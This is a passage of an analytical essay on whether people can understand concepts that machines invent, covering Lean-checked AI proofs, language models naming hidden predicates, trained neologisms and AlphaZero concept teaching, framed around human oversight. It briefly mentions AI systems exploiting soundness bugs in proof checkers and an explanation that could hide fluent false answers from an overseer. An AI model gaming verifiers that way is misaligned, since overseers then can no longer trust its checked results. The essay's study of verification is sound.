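Reachability shows possible influence, which may differ from actual influence. For example, unfolding f4 inside the output f5 gives f2(x,y) + f3(y) − f2(x,y), so f2 cancels and f5 always equals 4y. The search still lists f5 among the functions that f2 may influence. The function f2 could affect f5 only by crashing or never returning a value.

Tracing is therefore more reliable for showing that a component has no influence than for showing that it has one. If the graph is complete, tracing never misses a real influence, but it can report influences that don't exist. No algorithm can remove all of these false positives for arbitrary programs, since deciding whether a piece of code ever changes an output is at least as hard as deciding whether a program halts. Graphical models have the same problem, because influences along two open paths may cancel exactly. Reachability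 also ignores the size of an effect, so a change in the ninth decimal place counts as much as one that reverses a decision.

Dense connections are a bigger problem in practice. In the table, f1 and f3 can affect every output. Library learning makes such cases likely because its compression objective favors functions that many programs can reuse, and the most reused functions can affect many outputs.

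Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, recently had a team of Claude agents write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents produced 13 million lines of code and 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which 29,500 went into the final proof. A backward trace from the result would therefore let a reader skip only about 800 theorems, less than 3 percent. But because a computer can check the proof, nobody has to read the other 29,500 to know that the result is true.

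### Proofs that nobody has read

In an older online discussion of transparency, one participant suggested that a system is transparent when people can write valid proofs about how it behaves. Mathematics now has large examples of this kind of assurance without comprehension.

The Fermat proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A Lean proof may cite lemmas, which are smaller results proved along the way. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. A lemma counts as proved only if the kernel accepts its proof, which can rely only on axioms and lemmas that have already passed. If the kernel works correctly, the final theorem follows from the axioms, whatever the lemmas are about and whoever invented them.

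The kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what people think it means. Suppose a machine outputs a supposed proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. If its code defines "prime" as "odd number greater than one", the proof is easy (3 and 5, 5 and 7, 7 and 9, and so on), and the kernel will accept it. So a reader has to trace back from the statement, checking the definitions it uses and any definitions these rely on. The trace can leave out the proof, because any strange definitions the machine may have invented for use there can't make a correctly stated theorem false.

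The difference between the two traces can be enormous. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million uncommented lines, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument, and a prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages. According to Maier, nobody can explain the whole proof.

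The statement, by contrast, fits on one line, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* points out. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and Alpöge did not write it. People checked the definitions behind it by hand and confirmed that they express the classical hypothesis.

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof for four reasons. Experts had vetted the statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly the vetted statement. Several checkers had accepted the proof, including two that are formally proved never to accept a false proof. Some of the slower runs were still going on 22 November, according to Maier, but no check had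 rejected anything.

For an overseer, this is the best evidence that a structure full of unfamiliar parts can be safe to rely on. People had to understand only one line and its supporting definitions, and a machine could check the 819,000 lemmas. The assurance still depends on the checkers. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean has had a soundness bug and that AI systems may exploit such flaws. Using several separately written kernels helps because they are unlikely to share the same mistake.

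### Correct and unreadable

In a larger release in October 2026, only some results had this protection. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 372 families of results, which came from giving the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain issues. About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena, and by 12 November three papers without it had been retracted because of a sign error.

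Those retractions fit the view that checking helps, but they don't show that the papers with Lean code are right. Xena adds that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on the release, such as checking whether the code proves the intended statement.

Many mathematicians found the papers hard to read. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, relayed another person's impression that most or all of them were difficult even for experts. The blog post *Slopocalypse* calls the collection a disorganized mess and asks why nobody prompted the model to organize it. Three weeks before the release, Cohn (2026) wrote in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that AI solutions in general are often "cryptic, messy, ad hoc, poorly motivated", even when they are correct and contain important new ideas.

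Bad writing may explain part of the difficulty. The person quoted by theHigherGeometer knew of someone who had asked Claude for a better version of one paper and got one. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI also promised better exposition in future releases. If a rewrite is enough to make a proof clear, people were capable of understanding its concepts.

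However, a readable text may not match the proof that the machine checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false argument for the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the chatbot to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The kernel's approval therefore does not show whether the argument they submitted was valid.

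Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper controls a result using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They claim only that the Lean code does not verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. An overseer needs to be as cautious about a written explanation of a checked proof as about the label "tree" on a node.

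Some mathematicians think assurance of this kind is worth little even when every check succeeds. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, hold that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read it, criticized it and absorbed it into their own work. They consider a mass of unread proofs a form of pollution because it uses up the limited attention people have for this work. Cohn argues that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, since people who lack understanding often ask the wrong question and get an unhelpful answer.

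This is a serious objection to treating a collection of proofs as progress in mathematics, but it has less force when an overseer has a specific question. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. A natural requirement is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A company that wants this guarantee doesn't need to understand how the proof works.

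Cohn's point applies again when the requirement is hard to state. Programmers can exactly define every term in the rule about compressed files, but not every term in "this treatment is good for the patient." If an AI's model of medicine contains latent primitives, a proof might show that its plan turns one of them on, but an overseer would still need to know what that primitive tracks. Machine checking reduces how much people have to understand, sometimes to a single line, but they still have to find out some other way what that line means in the world.

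Formal structure can also help people who only partly understand something. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about one of his own theorems and asked for a machine check. A slide deck from Lean (2026) describes how a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze compared the Lean software to an assistant that helps find a way through a jungle. The team could work on one step at a time because the software kept track of what each step needed.

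Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that proofs could become more readable through a method similar to library learning. He proposes measuring a proof by its length relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. The library's contents don't add to this length, so a proof in familiar terms is short. A machine can make a proof harder to follow by failing to invent a definition for a recurring pattern. On this view, a new primitive may help a reader even before it has a name. But length can measure comprehension only if readers know the library, and a library that a machine has compressed for its own use may be as unfamiliar to them as the proof.

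### Learning a world-model from its definitions

*Research Agenda*, a 2025 post on synthesizing "standalone world-models", applies the same idea to knowledge in general. It proposes building a powerful model of the world that is not part of an agent with its own goals. The model would be written in a symbolic language, so that interpreting it would be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at once. That would be hard, but people know how to learn both.

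People have a small working memory, so they understand complicated things by dividing them into levels. They divide a body into organs, tissues and cells, for example, and understand each level in terms of the parts below it. The author infers from this that the world itself can be described in steps that are "locally simple", meaning simple to anyone who has already learned the previous steps. A sufficiently good compressor should discover this structure, because storing shared information once takes less space than repeating it.

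The compressor might prefer a language that no human knows. To deal with this, the proposal measures length in a language people can read, such as Python. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that produces the data x. For any other general-purpose programming language L,

$$K_{\text{Python}}(x) \le K_L(x) + c_L$$

where c_L is the length of an interpreter for L written in Python. A compressor may therefore invent L, but it has to pay for the definition. The author argues that it would choose the cheapest definition, and that this can't be an opaque neural network, because every one of the network's parameters would add to the length. A chain of simple definitions should be cheaper, provided the world really has the assumed structure.

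A reader would then pick any part of the model, trace its terms back to definitions in plain Python, and learn the new terms one at a time from there. The eight-function library is a small example. To understand f7, a reader goes back through f4, f2 and f3 to f0 and f1, which contain only arithmetic. Working forward again, the reader learns that f0 adds three, f1 doubles and f3 quadruples. The remaining steps show that f7 computes xy + 7y + x + 3. Each step is easy, but the reader still doesn't know what the formula is for.

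The argument is weakest where it infers that each definition will be simple because the whole set is short. Compression minimizes the total length of the definitions, and the shortest total may include a few very dense ones. In code golf, programmers compete to write the shortest possible code, and they produce programs that other programmers struggle to read. The author expects some of this messiness and thinks practical adjustments can reduce it.

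The author also argues that human minds prove such models can exist, since people can parse their own world-models. But the fact that someone can use a concept in their own thinking doesn't show that anyone else could understand it from a description. In a footnote, the author grants that parts of our world-models may be accessible only to intuition, and would settle for a model we can understand as well as our own.

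The author's conclusion that readability adds only a fixed amount of computation also doesn't follow from the inequality above. The inequality limits the length of a description but not the time it takes to find it, and no algorithm can find the shortest description of arbitrary data.

Byrnes's worry about a world-model that nobody wrote applies here too. The proposal resolves it only if someone can build the compressor, and its author reports mixed progress. The theory for recovering high-level variables from low-level ones, which draws on Wentworth's research, is "well-developed". The theory for recognizing the same object in changing data is not yet formal, and work on dividing data into suitable sets has barely begun.

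A commenter with experience in program induction (inferring programs from examples) thought the plan would require revolutionizing that field or solving it completely. The commenter noted that researchers there have suggested hierarchical representations for decades and have long used neural methods to find them. When asked what advantage the new approach had, the author replied that explaining it in public might be unwise and promised to answer privately.

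## The view that missing names can be supplied or learned

People who hold the third view think most unlabeled primitives lack names only because nobody has found the right names yet. For example, someone who works out that f7 computes xy + 7y + x + 3 may still not know what the formula is for, but an engineer who recognized it could tell them in a word. A language model may be able to supply the name if people already have a word for what a primitive computes. Otherwise, people can coin a word and learn the concept, as students learn what "entropy" means.

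### Asking a language model for the name

In 2023, Grand and colleagues gave LILO a naming step called AutoDoc. After Stitch extracts a function, LILO sends it to a language model with some tasks whose solutions use it, and asks for a readable name and a short description. The model named fn_42 `vowel_regex`. Later requests include the earlier names, so a function that relied on "not fn_42" became `replace_consonant_with_substring`.

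One of the tasks the model was given was "if there is vowel replace that with s", so the request already contained the word it needed. In a domain where nobody can describe the tasks in English, AutoDoc would have only the code to work from.

Names also affected how well the language model that wrote LILO's programs performed. The table shows the average share of test tasks the model solved over three runs, without LILO's brute-force search.

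| Tasks | No library | Library with numbered functions | Library with names and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 76.1% | 53.2% | 62.9% |
| Questions about scenes | 88.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
| Drawing | 32.1% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

On text editing, adding the numbered functions lowered the model's score by 23 points, even though they made the example programs shorter. (Grand and colleagues report a drop of 31 points, but that figure compares the best runs.) Naming the functions recovered ten of those points. Names made no difference on the drawing tasks, and the scene results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. Even with names, the model never scored higher with the library than without it, although the full version of LILO, which includes the search, did better.

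The model was OpenAI's Codex, which is long obsolete, and a language model is not a human reader. Still, the result suggests that unfamiliar words can hinder a reader more than shorter code helps.

Some of AutoDoc's names and descriptions were poor or wrong. On the drawing tasks, it gave two polygon functions names about looping and rotating, which describe the code but not the picture. It also described one function as doubling a length that stays constant. Grand and colleagues noticed that, because AutoDoc works through the library in sequence, a statement that was correct for one function could reappear in the description of another where it was false.

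### Recovering names that people had removed

Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, tested the idea on logical rules. They wrote small sets of rules about family relations, arithmetic and similar subjects, replaced predicate names with placeholders such as h0, and asked seven language models to name the predicates. Each model answered three times and then chose the best of its own suggestions. Four of the models scored all the chosen names, giving 1 for a precise name, 0.5 for one that was correct but too general, and 0 for a wrong one. Fourteen people scored most of the same names on the same scale.

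The table counts the final choices that matched the original meaning.

| Model | Family relations (of 5) | Arithmetic (of 16) | Product and quotient, without definitions (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-o3mini | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Command R+ | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| FalconMamba 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

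Two of the zeros came from models that didn't follow instructions. Falcon3 named only one of the five family predicates, and FalconMamba just rewrote the arithmetic rules with different capital letters. The larger models did well, and since most of these trials date from early 2025, current models would probably do better.

The last column comes from a single rule, which defines the least common multiple of two numbers as their product divided by their greatest common divisor (for 4 and 6, 24 divided by 2 is 12). The rule used placeholders for "product" and "quotient" without defining them, and only two of the seven models found suitable names. In the arithmetic set, where rules defined both operations, six of the seven named each one correctly. So the models seem to have relied heavily on definitions, which a latent primitive lacks. In one other test, six models recognized "parent" without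 a definition, from the grandparent rule alone, but that rule is a textbook example they had probably seen many times.

The model judges made mistakes too. For the undefined product, they preferred "findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate" to "computeProduct". The longer name describes where the predicate is used instead of what it computes, so it wouldn't help if the predicate appeared in another rule. The people preferred "computeProduct" by a wide margin (0.82 to 0.32).

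One arithmetic predicate meant "is a divisor of". Three of the seven models called it "divisible", which reverses the relation, and the model judges scored this higher than "isDivisor". The human judges ranked "isDivisor" first but still gave the "divisible" names average scores between 0.39 and 0.50. They were also lenient with "ancestor" as a name for the parent relation. Four of the fourteen gave it full marks, and another four gave it half marks. Half marks are defensible because every parent is an ancestor, but full marks are not.

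Gentili and colleagues also ran Popper, an inductive logic programming system, on a map of ordinary and one-way roads. Popper invented a predicate, inv1, that covers both kinds of road. Four of the six models tested on it gave it an acceptable name, such as "directly connected". The models are unlikely to have seen the problem before, because Gentili and colleagues designed it themselves. But the problem's base vocabulary was as familiar as "mother" and "father".

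### Twenty-four predicates from chemistry

The hardest test used existing rules about molecular structure that researchers use to predict whether a compound causes mutations. Gentili and colleagues hid the names of 24 predicates and reported names that ChatGPT-4o and o3-mini suggested. Some were clearly close to the originals, such as "nitro group count" for the number of nitro groups. The researchers had difficulty telling whether the rest were meaningful and concluded that a chemist should decide. For the same reason, the fourteen human judges didn't score these names. The researchers later called their approach "unsuccessful" on this dataset.

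A layperson can't judge whether the models' suggestions are correct. Anthracene and phenanthrene each consist of three benzene rings, joined in a straight line in anthracene and in a bent one in phenanthrene. Neither o3-mini nor ChatGPT-4o produced either name. For anthracene, o3-mini proposed a "fused aromatic tricyclic system" with "no bridge", and for phenanthrene the same system "with bridge". ChatGPT-4o called an aromatic ring of five carbon atoms a "cyclopentadiene ring", which sounds expert but is wrong because cyclopentadiene isn't aromatic.

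Gentili and colleagues partly blame the test. They had hidden nearly all the names, which left the models with very little background knowledge, and they consider this unrealistic. The situation is unusual for a small set of rules, because the base vocabulary keeps its names, but less so in a layered library, where most definitions mention other invented concepts.

In principle, a model could name such a library from the bottom up. Gentili and colleagues tried this on the arithmetic rules with three of the weaker models, asking for one name at a time and filling in the correct earlier names. FalconMamba rose from 0 correct names to 11, while Falcon3 fell from 12 to 10 and Llama from 9 to 8. These models had correct names to build on, though, and a model without them can make errors like AutoDoc's.

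The chemistry result matters most for the dispute because names are easiest to check when people least need them. Anyone can confirm within seconds that inv means "parent", but they would have understood inv without being told. Laypeople would benefit much more from names for the chemical predicates, but they can't tell whether those names are right. A chemist can, but could also have read the rules without the names. Gentili and colleagues could at least compare new names with the original ones. A primitive that matches no human concept has no original name, and perhaps no expert could judge a new one.

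### Coining words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose that researchers coin words for machine concepts that no existing word fits, and bring those words into ordinary language. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so machines have some concepts that people lack, and even concepts that seem shared turn out to differ.

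Hewitt and his co-authors' first reason for coining new words is that words are short and easy to combine. Critics may object that a long description in existing words would do, and Hewitt and his co-authors accept that one may always be possible. But without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could hardly form "houseboat".

They also think a strange word is safer than a familiar one. OpenAI researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a network unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind readers that the unit probably tracks something different from what people mean by sentiment. Wentworth similarly said that numbered units at least make our ignorance obvious. If they are right, AutoDoc sometimes makes matters worse by replacing a number with a confident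 description that may be false.

A placeholder name already lets people refer to a primitive. Since 2016, Go players have used the short phrase "move 37" to discuss a move that surprised them when the program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it, and they say nobody yet understands the general concept behind move 37. They expect a new word to succeed only if people could learn the concept with some help.

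They propose a way to create such words for language models. A researcher adds a word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example is a request that contains the word, with a preferred response and a rejected one, so the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the two.

In one trial, the new word had to convey the human idea of variety. Google's Gemma model nearly always picks 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so its expected chance of finding a secret number is only about 20 percent even after 100 guesses, compared with 69 percent for ten random guesses. When the request included the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of finding the number rose sharply.

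Another trial went the other way, from machine to human. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a new word on the best and worst of them. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The researchers noticed effusive language in a good answer and a refusal in a bad one. The difference in scores is small, and they could describe what they learned in ordinary English, so this trial doesn't show that people need the new word.

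### When a description works for the machine

In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and one-sentence answers, in a small Gemma model. They then asked the model to explain each word by giving synonyms and answering twelve open questions, such as what kind of response the word describes. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into a description of the word.

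To check these explanations, they replaced the new word in a request with its synonym or description and measured whether Gemma behaved in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. If b is Gemma's normal score on some measure, t the score of the training examples and x the score with the replacement, then

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{x-b}{t-b}$$

For instance, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. A description that brought the average down to 10 would close 79 percent of the gap ((10 − 42.9)/(1.2 − 42.9) ≈ 0.79).

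| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answer | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked almost as well as the trained words for most concepts, while single synonyms usually failed. This supports the idea that a model can partly describe a concept it learned only from examples. But a machine read the descriptions in this test, and a description that works for a machine may not inform a person.

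In an earlier informal experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for its word meaning a one-sentence answer. Few people would know what to do if asked for "a lack answer", but when the researchers asked Gemma for one, the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

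The description for "wrong answer" has a similar problem, even though it closed 127 percent of the gap. It tells the model to sound confused or be unhelpful, and to reply with a random word or string of characters. Answers like that are wrong, so the description passes the test. But an overseer who read it would expect gibberish and might miss a fluent answer with a false date.

People also chose the seven concepts and already had words for them. A later experiment in the same study came closer to a machine's own concept by training a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can define this property but would struggle to recognize it in a text. With the trained word, 67 percent of Gemma's responses had the property, compared with 28 percent when the researchers gave it five examples instead. Gemma could therefore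 learn a word for a concept that people can hardly perceive, but nobody tested whether people could learn to use the word as well.

### Teaching a concept through examples

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concept comes from chess. AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts that the best players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

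They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, applied to the network's internal activity, z. To find concepts that involve planning, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered. They looked for weights that satisfy

$$v \cdot z^{+} \ge v \cdot z^{-}$$

for each pair, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a worse one. Many lists of weights may satisfy this, so they used convex optimization to find one in which most weights are zero.

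The search produced many candidates. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version, compares finding a meaningful new concept to finding a needle in a haystack. Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if it was novel and teachable. They counted it as novel if it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. To test whether it could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether that version chose better moves in new ones.

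The four grandmasters had all won world titles in classical, blitz or women's chess. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally faced new positions based on the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often at the end than at the start, although some gained far more than others. The teaching material consisted of positions and moves, with no names or verbal definitions for the concepts.

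This is a success for the third view, since the concepts came from a neural network, supposedly the hardest case. It also suggests that names matter less than either side of the dispute assumes, because people can learn a concept from good examples before anyone has a word for it.

But with only four players, the size of the effect is uncertain, and their improvement may have a simpler explanation. A grandmaster who noticed that AlphaZero's solutions were often surprising could do better by distrusting the obvious move, without learning any particular concept. Comparing the four with players who had studied AlphaZero's moves for unrelated concepts would help distinguish the two explanations.

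The selection matters even more to an overseer. Schut and colleagues discarded the candidate concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn, which made sense because they wanted to improve human play. But an overseer can't discard a concept just because it is hard to teach, since a dangerous decision may depend on it.

Human concepts may also fit worst in the parts of a system that matter most. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers that drive its performance. A person who labeled the early layers correctly might overestimate how much of the network they understood.

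### A hundred thousand discovered concepts

Teaching grandmasters a few concepts takes time, and a large system may contain far too many to teach this way. The company Guide Labs says it has made labeling easier by building a language model, Steerling-8B, whose internal activity separates into individual concepts. According to *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the company trained the model on about 33,000 concepts people had specified, and the model formed about 100,000 more on its own. Another component captures whatever fits neither group.

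Guide Labs labels a discovered concept by looking at the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the concept promotes most strongly in the model's output. If the tokens share a theme, the company uses it as the label. It reports concepts for British spelling, for typographical errors and for "you" in six languages.

These are the company's claims about its own product, and its quality scores don't establish that they are true. The discovered concepts mostly score between 0.20 and 0.30 on coherence, which is computed from the model's internal representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the specified ones. The discovered concepts score about as well as the specified ones on crispness and usefulness, but those scores come from a language model that saw only each concept's top tokens and label. The post also includes a game in which readers match labels to groups of tokens. Success in the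 game shows that a label summarizes the tokens it came from, but not that it predicts what the concept does in new text.

The method also helps little with the concepts in dispute. It finds a label only when a person or a language model recognizes a theme, so a concept that matches nothing people know would look like an incoherent list of tokens. A person spending one minute per label would also need about 42 forty-hour weeks to look at all 100,000 concepts once, without testing any of them.

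### Checking a supplied name

A plausible name can be wrong, and readers may then stop examining the definition. One way to check a name is to show it to people without the definition, ask them to predict the primitive's outputs for certain inputs, and compare their predictions with the actual outputs. The choice of inputs matters because a test that uses only parents and their children would not reveal that a primitive named "parent" actually means "ancestor".

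Suppose Ann is Ben's mother, Ben is Cal's father and Cal is Dee's father. The parent relation holds for three of the twelve ordered pairs these four people form. If somebody labels that relation "ancestor", a reader who relies on the label will predict that it holds for six pairs, the correct three plus Ann–Cal, Ann–Dee and Ben–Dee. The reader will be right about nine of the twelve pairs.

The label "sibling" would score equally well. Nobody in this family has a sibling, so the reader would predict "false" for every pair and again be right about nine. The percentage of correct predictions therefore can't distinguish a name that is slightly too broad from one that is completely wrong. The tester needs to count wrong "true" predictions and wrong "false" predictions separately.

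Confirming examples won't show that "ancestor" is wrong either, because it is correct for every pair where the parent relation holds. Only three of the twelve pairs reveal the mistake, and a tester who picked three pairs at random would miss all of them 38 percent of the time. Searching for counterexamples works better. These are inputs for which the name and the primitive should give different answers if the name is wrong. A tester can distinguish "ancestor" from "parent" by trying a grandmother and her grandchild, and "is divisible by" from "is a divisor of" by trying 3 and 12 in both orders.

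Some of the names that Gentili and colleagues accepted might fail such a test. Two models named the road predicate inv1 "is connected". If a one-way street leads from A to B, inv1 holds from A to B but not from B to A, whereas many readers would expect a connection to work both ways. LILO's consonant function may also fail. It looks for anything that is not a vowel, which, read literally, includes a hyphen or the digit 7, though nobody would notice this if the inputs were ordinary words.

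A proposed name is easier to test when the primitive is defined, because the definition shows which cases to try. A reader who sees that the parent relation covers only mothers and fathers will think to try a grandmother. If the proposed name also has a formal definition, a computer can search for inputs on which the two definitions disagree, and for a limited set of inputs it can establish that there are none. With a latent primitive, such as the hidden node H in the clinic model, a tester can only guess which cases might separate "infection" from the nurse's habit.

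When no human word fits a concept, a tester has no established meaning to compare the primitive with. The tester can still check whether someone who claims to have learned the concept can predict new cases, as the grandmasters had to do in their final set of positions. This test requires people who can learn the concept, and the evidence that people can do so comes from four of the strongest chess players in the world.

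## Whether definitions and connections can fix what a symbol means

A tester can check the name "parent" against the definition of inv, but the hidden node H has no definition to check a name against. This practical difference comes from a theoretical one in how far structure alone determines what a symbol refers to. Logicians have a standard answer for defined symbols, but philosophers have argued about latent ones since the 1920s.

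### Two criteria for a definition

Suppose we add a symbol to a language L by defining it, and call the enlarged language L⁺. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two criteria that the definition should meet:

- *Eliminability*: for every formula of L⁺ there is a formula of L that is provably equivalent to it in L⁺.
- *Conservativeness*: every formula of L that we can prove in L⁺ we could already prove in L.

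So we can rewrite any statement that uses the new symbol as one that doesn't, and the symbol adds no new claims about the old subject matter.

The two rules for inv state when it holds but not when it fails. As Cropper and Dumančić explain, inductive logic programming usually treats anything not known to be true as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. With this assumption, the two rules amount to

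$$\mathrm{inv}(X,Y) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{mother}(X,Y) \lor \mathrm{father}(X,Y)$$

Unfolding then removes inv from any statement. For example, "some Y is an inv of both X and Z" becomes "some Y is the mother or father of X and the mother or father of Z". The same replacement turns any proof that uses inv into one that doesn't, so the definition is also conservative.

A learner could break conservativeness by adding the rule that nobody is their own inv. This implies that nobody is their own mother, which doesn't follow from the definition. An overseer who finds such a rule should treat it as a claim about families and check it against the records.

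A definition that meets both criteria gives the new symbol exactly one reading for each reading of the old ones. Four people form sixteen ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different relations could hold among them. Once we know who is whose mother or father, the definition of inv picks out one of these relations, but it fixes the meaning of inv only as far as the meanings of "mother" and "father" are fixed.

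Recursive inventions don't fit the standard form for definitions, in which the defining expression may not contain the defined symbol. Cropper and Dumančić give a learned program that finds the last element of a list. If the list has one element, the program returns it. Otherwise, it finds the last element of the tail (the list without its first element). No single unfolding covers lists of every length, but a list of three elements reduces to a list of one in two steps.

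Some recursive rules leave more undetermined. Suppose the only rule for a predicate is that people have it if one of their friends does, and that Ann and Ben have no friends but each other. Then both might have it or neither might. Under the closed-world assumption, neither has it, because nothing proves that either does. A reader therefore has to know how the system runs recursive rules.

### What a reader may still lack

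In *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell called definitions mere "typographical conveniences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this view. A definition adds no new truth conditions, but it can add a concept that no single predicate of the old language expressed.

Suppose a system invents a predicate for whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A reader can apply this definition to any number, so it's clear what the predicate refers to. But a reader who has never heard of primes wouldn't learn from the definition that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, which is a large part of why mathematicians care about primes. The reader could learn this by studying how the predicate behaves, without investigating further what it refers to.

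### How unfolded definitions grow

Eliminability guarantees that a version in the base vocabulary exists, but not that it is short. Suppose a learner extends the grandparent program with a predicate for a grandparent's grandparent, then adds another that applies the first twice to span eight generations, and so on. Each new predicate adds one rule with three literals.

| Generations spanned | Literals with invented primitives | Rules after unfolding | Literals after unfolding |
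|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 80 |
| 8 | 13 | 256 | 2,304 |
| 16 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,114,112 |

Each generation can pass through a mother or a father, so g generations require 2^g rules. Each rule has g conditions and one conclusion, so there are (g + 1) × 2^g literals in total.

The expanded definition grows so quickly partly because the format doesn't allow "or" inside a rule. A language that allows it needs only 32 mentions of "mother" or "father" to cover sixteen generations. But that number still doubles with every layer, so thirty layers would need more than two billion mentions.

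"Ancestor sixteen generations back" is not much harder to understand than "grandparent". A reader can reach it in four steps by learning one layer at a time, whereas the same definition written in the base vocabulary takes a million literals. Reading a deep library therefore means learning the intermediate concepts, and if one of them is too hard to learn, the reader can't understand anything built on it. This lends some support to Wentworth's view, because a definition can fix a symbol's reference and still be useless to a person.

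### Swapping the states of a hidden variable

The clinic's hidden node H has no definition, only probabilities. A version with two symptoms, fever (F) and cough (C), is enough to show what these leave open. The model gives each combination of symptoms the probability

$$P(F,C) = \sum_{h} P(h)\,P(F \mid h)\,P(C \mid h)$$

where h runs over the two states "on" and "off". The right-hand column below exchanges the states.

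| Probability | Original | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| H is on | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fever when H is on | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Fever when H is off | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Cough when H is on | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Cough when H is off | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In the original, the chance of both symptoms is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.182. The swap reverses the order of the two products, which doesn't change their sum. The same holds for every other combination and for any number of symptoms, so both columns fit any record of symptoms equally well. Ten such nodes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good labelings.

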